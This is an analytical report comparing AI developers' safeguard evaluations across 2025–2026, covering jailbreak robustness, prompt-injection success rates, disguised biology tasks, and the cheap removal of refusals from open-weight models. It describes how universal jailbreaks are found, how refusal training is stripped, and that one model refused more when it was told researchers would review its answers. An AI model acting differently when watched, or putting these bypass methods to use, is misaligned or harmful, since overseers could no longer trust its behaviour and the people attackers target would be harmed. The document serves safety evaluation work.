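The AgentHarm rate rose from 14% for Grok 4.1's reasoning version to 30% for Grok 4.20. In xAI's tests with AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injections against agents, attacks succeeded 2% of the time on Grok 4, 5% on Grok 4.1's reasoning version and 33% on Grok 4.20. In both the November and April cards, xAI wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and that the company would explore further safeguards. The Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards don't report results for either test.

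For Grok 4.20, xAI also ran an automated audit of three successive models. The auditing tool builds detailed scenarios that pressure a model into a certain kind of behavior, then records how often the behavior occurs. These are the results for cooperation with misuse:

| Scenario | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Agent with tools | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| With a standing instruction that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

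This is the most useful evidence in the cards for changes between releases, because xAI ran the same audit on all three models and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failures. Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4 in every row. At launch, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, and it published the audit nearly five months later. Grok 4.20 recovered in chat and roughly matched Grok 4 as an agent, but it was twice as likely as Grok 4 to go along with a standing instruction that encouraged misuse. xAI called this a side effect of training the model to follow standing instructions more closely.

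xAI's own audit found no clear improvement in resistance to misuse between July 2025 and April 2026. Its headline refusal figures were close to perfect at the start and end of that period.

### What xAI leaves out of its cards

xAI wrote the harmful requests for its main test and hasn't published them. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI lists twelve kinds of conduct that the test covers, including child sexual exploitation, weapons, hacking and attacks on infrastructure. The list leaves out harassment and copyright, which are both in HarmBench.

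This partly explains why Grok 4 could answer 0% of xAI's plain requests yet score only 0.40 on HELM's version of HarmBench, which also uses no jailbreaks. If a quarter of the requests in HELM's version concern copyright, as in the original, a model that answered all of those and refused everything else would score 0.75. Grok 4 scored 0.35 lower than that, so it must also have lost points on requests about other subjects. HELM may also have tested Grok 4 without xAI's standing instruction.

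xAI writes that a separate model judges the answers, but it also doesn't name that model or report how often people checked its judgments. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 2,500, that would account for Grok 4.6's entire 0.04%. Rounding can also hide failures, because a rate of 0.00 can stand for anything below 0.5%, which is up to 14 answers on 3,000 requests.

xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to attack, but it did not name them or include their findings. The answer rates also do not cover the images that Grok's apps can generate, and those images had already caused a public scandal by then.

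### How Grok 4.5 could score 0.73% and still be cheap to jailbreak

In July 2026, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 "stays robust", answering 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreaks. That same month, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for it at an average cost of $58. Both results can be right, because a model can have a low average answer rate and still be vulnerable to a few reusable jailbreaks.

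FAR.AI's numbers allow a rough check. Of its 1,000 random jailbreaks, 63 were universal. Suppose that each of these worked in only one of the five fields, at exactly the 75% threshold, and that the other 937 never worked. The average success rate over all jailbreaks and fields would then be

0.063 × 0.75 × 1/5 ≈ 0.9%

which is the lowest average consistent with FAR.AI's result and is not far above xAI's 0.73%. Yet an attacker who drew jailbreaks at random from that collection would find a universal one about once in every 16 tries.

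The same calculation for the 500 jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert built gives a minimum average of about 12%, some 16 times xAI's 0.73%. xAI's average could only be this low if its jailbreaks were much weaker than the expert's or its requests were much easier to refuse. xAI says its set includes recent and "state-of-the-art" attacks. But it also trains its models against attacks it knows about, so its test probably consists largely of attacks that Grok has learned to resist, and is most likely to lack new combinations.

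How FAR.AI accessed Grok may also have mattered. SpaceXAI writes in the Grok 4.5 card that the model "may be augmented" with filters for the most severe harms, and in the Grok 4.6 card that these filters run on "some deployment surfaces", which it doesn't list. FAR.AI tested the API. If some filters protected only other products, the company's figures could reflect a better-protected Grok than the one FAR.AI attacked.

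xAI did compare Grok with its rivals in one test of safeguards, which it calls HackerBench. It mixes harmless cybersecurity tasks with harmful and borderline requests that, in xAI's view, a model should refuse. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the harmful and borderline requests, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the Grok 4.6 card, the new Grok is at 6.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 35.7%. All of them refused at most about 1% of the harmless tasks.

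That ranking is the reverse of FAR.AI's. The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. A company that writes its own test decides which borderline requests count as failures, and OpenAI may permit some that xAI forbids. FAR.AI measured how well each model's safeguards withstand attack. A model with permissive rules and strong defenses would do badly on HackerBench and well on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

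xAI's next card seems to report a large gain. Answers under "standard" jailbreaks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6. But the July figure covered attacks over several turns as well as single messages, and the August card puts attacks in longer conversations in a separate row. Grok 4.6 answered 1.0% of those, and the entry for Grok 4.5 is blank. Some of the fall may therefore come from moving the harder attacks to another row.

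On StrongREJECT, the only public test in that part of the card, the answer rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. If xAI sent each of the test's 313 requests once, the rates correspond to about 5 and 12 answers, and chance could produce that difference. The result is weak evidence of a decline and doesn't support a claim of improvement.

### LatchBio's study of Grok 4.6

The best outside evidence comes from biology. *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard for biological research questions, found nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. So Grok 4.20 was good at distinguishing clearly dangerous questions from harmless ones, which supports xAI's claims about requests made without a jailbreak.

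Disguised requests are harder for models to handle correctly. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduces BioSecBench-Refusal, a test for AI agents that do biological research. It pairs routine tasks taken from published work with 46 "red-team" tasks, which look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard in the files or the framing. A model that reacts to alarming words will block the routine tasks and miss the disguised ones.

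LatchBio, a biology software company, ran this test on Grok. In its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, an earlier Grok and GPT-5.5 correctly refused only about 13% of the red-team tasks, and 14.5% to 19.6% when the researchers presented the work as a biosecurity evaluation. The company published results for Grok 4.6 on 1 September 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model exceeded 50% on both.

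LatchBio reports that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself rather than from filters or blocks on the API. The other models it tested relied overwhelmingly on such blocks. For example, LatchBio found that an API filter caused two thirds of GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks in one setup. Grok would inspect the files and decline if they contradicted the stated purpose. It could also help with research on neutralizing a toxin while refusing to redesign one, whereas a filter that checks only for dangerous subjects would treat both tasks alike.

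Grok's filters caught almost nothing on LatchBio's test, so when the model misjudged a task, usually nothing else blocked it. LatchBio tested disguised tasks rather than jailbreaks, so its results don't show whether Grok's judgment would withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

Grok 4.6 also let through about 41% of the disguised hazards. With 46 such tasks, the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way, before counting differences between the setups. Grok 4.6 failed to complete about a third of the routine work, although LatchBio found no mistaken refusals on its other biology tests. SpaceXAI writes that it considers refusing useful biology "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A company that weighs the two errors equally will accept dangerous answers more often than one that gives priority to preventing misuse.

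Neither LatchBio nor SpaceXAI says who commissioned the study or whether anyone paid for it. SpaceXAI calls it independent, but published its own announcement the same day and describes LatchBio's work as complementing its internal tests. *Latch Biosecurity* advertises model audits and red-teaming by LatchBio, so AI developers are potential customers. LatchBio saw a large improvement over the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested, so xAI changed the model after release but kept the same name. Neither company says whether xAI saw the earlier results before changing the model. If it did, part of the gain could come from tuning to this kind of test.

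### What improved

The last table compares xAI's results with those of outside testers. FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, and Ma and colleagues tested the cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Model | What xAI reported | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nothing at launch; six weeks later, 0–1% answered under jailbreaks | Failed most of SplxAI's tests without a protective instruction |
| Grok 4.1 | 0–2% answered under jailbreaks; a later audit found it worse than Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 46% of the time under jailbreaks |
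| Grok 4.20 | 0–2% answered under jailbreaks; 30% on AgentHarm | Refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts and 3% of harmless ones |
| Grok 4.3 | No figures in the six cards | Ten expert-made universal jailbreaks in biology |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.73% answered under jailbreaks | No universal jailbreak in biology, but many in the other four fields |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.04% answered under standard jailbreaks | Refused 59% of disguised biology hazards |

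The improvement in biology is the most credible because three testers found it using different methods. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, though its grader may have missed some. LatchBio found a rise from under 20% to 59% on disguised tasks. In xAI's own tests, the biology refusal rate rose from 97.9% to 100% between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, but this adds little evidence because the difference would be a single answer on a test of 48 requests.

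If the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 would have passed FAR.AI's test, xAI's safeguard lag in biology was about 14 months.

Outside biology, the only evidence that Grok has become more resistant to jailbreaks comes from xAI's private tests. FAR.AI's counts in the other four fields did not clearly fall between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. It is unknown whether Grok has become harder to misuse as an agent, since xAI's last published figures on AgentHarm and AgentDojo were its worst. Grok 4.7, which Deutscher covered with "safety upgrades" in the headline, came out after FAR.AI's July leaderboard and LatchBio's study.

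## Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, and the limits of safeguards in open-weight models

Safety records vary among Chinese companies that publish their models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI), probably withstood attacks better than DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot AI's record looks more like DeepSeek's, because its Kimi models have gained ability quickly while testers kept finding weak safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen models have had too few comparable tests to track their safety from one release to the next. Anyone who downloads a model from these three companies can also remove its refusals, a problem that developers with private weights do not face.

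### Z.ai's GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment is the most detailed outside test of any of these companies' safeguards. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights with no filter added, so the results reflect only the safeguards Z.ai trained into the model.

| Test | Size | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, sent plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
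| Building exploits as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Not stated | Answered more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks, on 4 malicious tasks by 3 routes | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks that a program refines | 1 malicious task, 5 runs | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as US models |

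The first two rows probably differ because of how the requests were worded. Each of CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The ten exploit tasks stated no such purpose, and the model worked on all of them. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and building one is a large part of many cyberattacks. The model seems to have learned to respond to the stated purpose rather than to what the task would let someone do, so an attacker could avoid a refusal by leaving the purpose out.

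Refusing every exploit task would not be a good answer either, because security staff build exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. The test had only ten tasks, so GLM-5.2 could refuse up to about a quarter of such work and still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of them (0.74^10).

The most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to the malicious requests less detailed. As with Grok, this is partly a sign that the jailbreaks, all public, were weak. CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks.

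Only the American models ran with filters, which probably explains part of their lead over GLM-5.2 in biology. CAISI ran all three Chinese models the same way, so GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 must come from the models themselves. That lead is the best evidence that an open-weight developer can do better than DeepSeek did.

### GLM-5.3 and the delayed weights

Z.ai made its next model, GLM-5.3, by training GLM-5.2 further. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company said the model had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to need safety tests before its weights were published. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights (ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos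 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

Z.ai also said that it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training is built into the weights that people download.

Six weeks later, Anthropic tested the model's remaining safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and has warned for months about models of this kind, so it had reasons to publish a result unflattering to GLM-5.3. The wide range also suggests that success depended a good deal on the technique or the type of request.

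The 64% to 100% is much worse than GLM-5.2's result in July, but this doesn't mean that Z.ai weakened its safeguards, because CAISI and Anthropic used different requests and attacks, and nobody has published one test of both models' safeguards. The change in ability is clearer. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, reports a test in which models try to build complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders because of this skill. On a second test, GLM-5.2 scored zero, GLM-5.3 4% and Mythos Preview 6%.

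Z.ai took more care than DeepSeek in both training and releasing GLM-5.3, but it still published a model nearly as capable at hacking as one that a leading developer had withheld. Delaying the release of the weights gave defenders some time, but it could not change what an attacker could do with the model afterwards.

### Moonshot from K2 Thinking to K3

Moonshot's record starts with CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, soon after the model's release in November 2025, which covered ability and censorship but not safeguards. CAISI found the model a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. When asked questions in Chinese, the model aligned with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A model that repeats political talking points can be strict or lax about weapons, so these figures are weak evidence of how it handles misuse.

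The next model, K2.5, refused far fewer questions about weapons than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, according to *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026).

Two tests of K2.6 gave conflicting results. In RefusalBench it refused nearly all the clearly dangerous biology prompts and nine in ten harmless ones, but in CAISI's July test it answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 did. The questions may have been worded differently, or RefusalBench may have used a hosted version of K2.6 with a filter, whereas CAISI ran the bare weights. Either way, a model that refuses so many harmless questions has not caught up with those of the leading developers, which block dangerous requests while refusing far fewer harmless ones.

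Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, and the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined it together a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The open release does not excuse this result, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights and could technically have filtered requests to the hosted model.

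K3's hacking ability was at least limited. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20. K3 did beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, only a month after that model's release.

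### Alibaba's Qwen

Many safety studies use Qwen models, usually as convenient models to experiment on rather than as the subject. CAISI included Qwen3-Next-80B in its censorship comparison with K2 Thinking. Qwen3-235B tends to refuse more when told that safety researchers will review its answer, but this result covers one model at one date, so it cannot show a trend.

Alibaba has also published Qwen3Guard, a filter that helps businesses that want protection but does not constrain people who want to misuse a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools very valuable to release but "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. Qwen3Guard's poor accuracy on new prompts suggests that even users who want protection should not rely on it alone.

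### Why open-weight developers find it harder to catch up

OpenAI could repair GPT-5.5's safeguards for every user at once, but Moonshot cannot do the same for K3 now that its weights are public. Moonshot can improve the refusals in its next model, but nobody has to upgrade. It also may not learn of problems with K3's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers cannot see how people use open-weight models after release, so they don't know when somebody has stripped the safeguards.

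Refusals are also easy to remove. A model learns to refuse only in post-training, so removing its refusals leaves most of its knowledge in place. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single feature of each model's internal activity. People remove refusals with a little further training or by editing the weights directly, a common method called "abliteration".

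Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is cheap. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to about 1%. Larger models cost more, but not prohibitively so. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, at about $1,200, though that figure comes from a personal blog and deserves some caution. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) report experiments on Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

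These prices look similar to FAR.AI's figures for finding a universal jailbreak, but a jailbreak may fail on some requests or stop working after a patch. A model stripped of its safeguards keeps answering nearly everything, and whoever paid to strip it can post it for others to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards.

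Stripping out refusal training can damage a model's other abilities, especially when somebody does it crudely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that most users have neither the skill nor a reason to try. For casual misuse, a model that refuses reliably is still safer than one that doesn't, even if both are open. The difference between GLM-5.2 and V4 therefore matters for casual misuse, but much less for a determined attacker. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models, since it tested only prompts and left the refusal training in place.

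The size of the largest models may offer some protection. K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the risk from the largest models "is concentrated among well-resourced actors". That is true of running such a model, but a person who wants help with an attack could use one that somebody else runs. A seller could remove the model's safeguards once and offer access from a country that does not object. Customers would need only an account, and the seller would have no reason to filter requests or report anyone.

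Open-weight models can also weaken the safeguards of closed ones. Attackers can study an open-weight model on their own machines, unmonitored and for as long as they like, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may use it to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. A leading developer may therefore have to defend against attacks worked out on a trailing developer's model.

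Moonshot and Z.ai could in principle match Anthropic on their own services by running similar filters, though K3's failure in July shows that Moonshot had not done so. Better refusals hardly narrow the gap for people who download the weights and remove the refusals. UK AISI warns that the growing cyber ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

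### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer that can't rely on refusals can try to make the model less able to help. The amount of useful help an attacker gets is roughly

share of requests answered × share of answers that work

Refusal training lowers the share of harmful requests a model answers but does not change how often its answers work. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and 90% of its answers work, so an attacker gets useful help on 4.5% of requests. If someone strips out the refusals, the model answers nearly every request, and the attacker gets useful help on about 90%. If the developer instead leaves the relevant material out of training, fewer answers work, and stripping out the refusals does not reverse that. The attacker has to teach the model what is missing, which takes suitable data and more computing power than removing refusals does.

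O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological weapons filtered out. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The models trained on filtered data did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after the main training.

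That is far better than refusals have done against the same kind of attack, but a filtered model could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it. An agent that can search the web or read files might find what its developer left out. The models were also small by current standards, so they might have struggled with dangerous biology even without filtering. Larger models are better at inferring things from related knowledge, and nobody has shown how well filtering works in models the size of GLM-5.3 or K3.

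Filtering training data has to start early to work this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists curating the training data among the ways to make open models resist harmful retraining, alongside better methods for removing knowledge from a finished model. It also says a worst-case test of an open model has to include malicious retraining, because attackers can do it.

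### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a version of this in October 2026. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, and the company found that the model's ability to hack rose steadily as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes two sources of the increase that Moonshot identified: security material mixed into a general dataset, and security tasks among the exercises in the final stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

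Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the target run its code. Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removals, and with two others. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21.

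| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, and no smaller test could produce them. If the test had 21 tasks, the removals lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. A test two or three times as large would also fit the percentages and would make the drop somewhat more convincing. The rise from K3 is much too large to be luck. Even if the figures are taken at face value, the removals reversed only 9.5 of the 57 points that the extra training added, about a sixth.

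Moonshot's tasks are probably easier than the Chrome flaws in the government test, because K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never managed to run its own code on the Chrome flaws. K3.1 Pro's 81% score means that the model Moonshot published in November is far better at this work than the one it published in July, but not that it can break into four out of five systems.

The removals probably did less than those in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. Moonshot started from K3, which had finished its main training, so it could only leave material out of later training. Hacking may also be a poor subject for filtering. A model that has never read about a particular pathogen can't easily guess the facts, but one that is very good at reading and debugging code already has most of what it needs to find a flaw. Moonshot could not remove that skill without making the model worse at coding.

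The lower scores for Moonshot's filtered version of K3.1 Pro also don't show whether it refuses more requests, because they measure only whether it can do the work. If the two versions were equally willing to help, a test that counts refusals would miss the change, but StrongREJECT could rate the filtered version as safer. A developer could therefore appear to narrow the safety gap on one kind of test and not on another, without its model refusing any more requests.

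A model that keeps a skill but refuses harmful requests can, at least in principle, help a company check its own systems and turn away a criminal. Reducing the skill makes the model less useful to both. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as those who maintain old code that rarely gets a security review, which may be why it removed only some of the skill.

Moonshot's stated aim was more modest than making K3.1 Pro harmless. According to Maier, it did not want an open model to extend what any model can do in hacking, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still less capable at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's figures, the removals took K3.1 Pro from just above the best open rival, V4.1-Flash, to just below it. Such a rule may let an open model's hacking skill rise as fast as the leading closed models improve, without requiring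 the protections that come with those models.

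## How far the leading developers moved

A trailing developer can improve and still fall further behind if the leaders improve faster. During 2025 the leading developers made their safeguards much harder for experts to break, at least in biology. On plain requests the leaders were already near the top of the scale, and xAI and DeepSeek narrowed the gap considerably. The leaders also weakened their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

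### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each model, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first model, because it still had a publicly known weakness. For the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

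UK AISI does not name the models or say whether the same company made both, so the comparison shows how much the strongest safeguards had changed but may not describe successive releases from one developer. It also rests on one search per model, in the field that developers defend most heavily.

Even the better-defended model lasted only seven hours. By December 2025 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. UK AISI later needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. This is not directly comparable with the seven-hour figure, which was for biological safeguards, because UK AISI has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology.

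A rough comparison with DeepSeek suggests that these improvements widened the gap, measured by the expert time needed to break a model. In May 2026 FAR.AI broke DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about 15 minutes with a public jailbreak, close to the 10 minutes that the first of UK AISI's models had lasted a year or more earlier. The tests covered different requests, so the times are not strictly comparable. But if they are even roughly right, a leading developer's model and DeepSeek's would both once have fallen within a quarter of an hour. By late 2025 the best-defended models took hours to break, while DeepSeek's still took minutes.

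### What raised the cost

The UK AI Security Institute credits the progress to three measures that several companies added. The first is better safety training, such as OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before it answers. The second is real-time monitoring, such as Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which are input and output filters trained on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The third is more work on finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

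Layers help because one jailbreak has to get past all of them. Suppose that 1 in 10 of an attacker's candidate jailbreaks defeats the model's training and 1 in 20 defeats the filter. If the two layers fail independently, the share that defeats both is

1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200

so the attacker has to try about 200 candidates on average instead of 10. Real layers overlap, since something that confuses the model may also confuse the filter, and the true gain is smaller. Quick repairs work differently. They take away the cheapest attacks, the ones already in circulation, and force an attacker to invent something. That was the difference between the 10-minute search and the seven-hour one.

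Progress was uneven. Some models released shortly before the report could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. UK AISI attributes the difference mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defenses and which models it chooses to protect best. Closed-weight models with weak safeguards were broken about as quickly as open-weight models, so keeping weights private helps only if a company uses the control it keeps to protect the model.

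Building a more capable model does not automatically give a company strong safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues suggested the same for adaptive attacks.

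The leaders' progress gives the public some time. UK AISI describes a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Strong safeguards on the most capable models lengthen that period, which governments and companies can use to prepare. But it ends when a poorly defended model with the same ability appears, and the report puts open models only four to eight months behind closed ones.

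### Plain requests, November 2025 to May 2026

The leading developers had almost no room to improve on plain requests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes scores from Stanford's HELM leaderboard that the institute retrieved on 31 May 2026, which can be compared with the scores it collected the previous November. AIR-Bench, a second HELM test, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Its score is the share of requests that a model properly refuses. Each cell gives the November score and then the May score.

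| Company | Models | HarmBench | XSTest | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.86 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.77 |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4.3 | 0.40 → 0.91 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.40 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | R1, V4-Pro | 0.47 → 0.68 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.78 |

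xAI trailed OpenAI by 58 points on HarmBench in November and by 8 in May. DeepSeek's deficit fell from 51 points to 31. On AIR-Bench the gaps shrank from 53 to 16 points for xAI and from 45 to 15 for DeepSeek. This is the clearest narrowing anywhere in the record, and nearly all of it came from the trailing developers' gains. The exception is Anthropic's 4-point fall on AIR-Bench, which may only reflect a change from a mid-sized model to a large one.

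Grok's XSTest score barely changed, so xAI does not seem to have achieved its gain by making the model refuse more harmless requests. Google may have, since Gemini's HarmBench score rose by 22 points while its XSTest score fell by 24. Google's 0.77 on AIR-Bench is unreliable, because the index gives the same model more than 0.8 in all four categories that make up the total.

DeepSeek's gain is hard to interpret. The company attributed much of R1's poor HarmBench result to requests for copyrighted text, which make up about a quarter of the original test. A model could gain 21 points by learning to refuse those requests, without refusing any more of the other harmful ones.

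HELM's published averages are misleading about misuse. DeepSeek's average fell from 0.87 to 0.80 over the same months, even though its HarmBench score rose, because its score on BBQ, a test of social bias, dropped from 0.97 to 0.49. BBQ also held back xAI's average, which rose by only 3 points while its HarmBench score rose by 51.

### The same models under attack

HELM uses no jailbreaks, so its scores cannot be compared with those of FAR.AI, Gray Swan or CAISI. However, the index describes its HarmBench scores as a measure of jailbreak resistance.

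For May 2026 the index also includes a test that does use attacks, Agent Red Teaming, which measures how well agents withstand malicious users and prompt injections. The results come from a dashboard published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The dashboard also gives results on hazardous virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. The index calls these results a refusal rate, but the dashboard treats lower numbers as better in its average, so they must be the share of questions that a model did not refuse.

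| Model | HarmBench on HELM (higher is better) | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) | Hazardous virology questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 41.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 44.5 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 68.0 | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 90.1 | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.80 | 75.8 | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.68 | 90.9 | 100% |

Grok 4.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 on HarmBench, trailing by 8 points, but under attack it trailed by almost 49 points and was about level with DeepSeek. FAR.AI's results two months later, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, agree with the scores under attack.

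The ranking in the virology column differs from the usual one. Grok 4.3 was about as strict as Claude and much stricter than GPT-5.5, which fits the other evidence that xAI improved first in biology. OpenAI may permit some expert questions that should be refused by the test's standard, because troubleshooting advice is also useful to ordinary researchers. In that case, GPT-5.5's 84% would reflect OpenAI's policy and would be weak evidence of how well OpenAI enforces it.

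Concordia AI's monitoring of 15 developers shows the same split for the previous year. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, scored models for ability and for safety in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and combined the two scores into a risk index. GPT and Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and Grok's rose sharply for loss of control.

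A more capable model has a higher risk index if nothing else changes, so DeepSeek's falling index suggests that its refusals improved. CAISI found no such improvement between R1-0528 and V3.1. The results probably differ because Concordia's biology safety tests counted refusals of harmful questions, whereas CAISI used a jailbreak. In a separate Concordia test with 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100, and one model in five scored below 60.

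Concordia also found that models which reason at length before answering were far more capable than other models, but about equally safe. While the leading developers held steady, the highest risk index of any model rose over the year by 17% in chemistry, 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology and 50% in loss of control, mainly because the riskiest models had become more capable.

### Company grades

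The Future of Life Institute also grades the companies themselves. A panel of outside experts uses the evidence to grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and the overall score is the average of those grades. The institute published the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in December 2024, the second, *AI Safety Index* (2025), in July 2025, and the third in December 2025. The fourth, published in July 2026, was still the latest in early December 2026.

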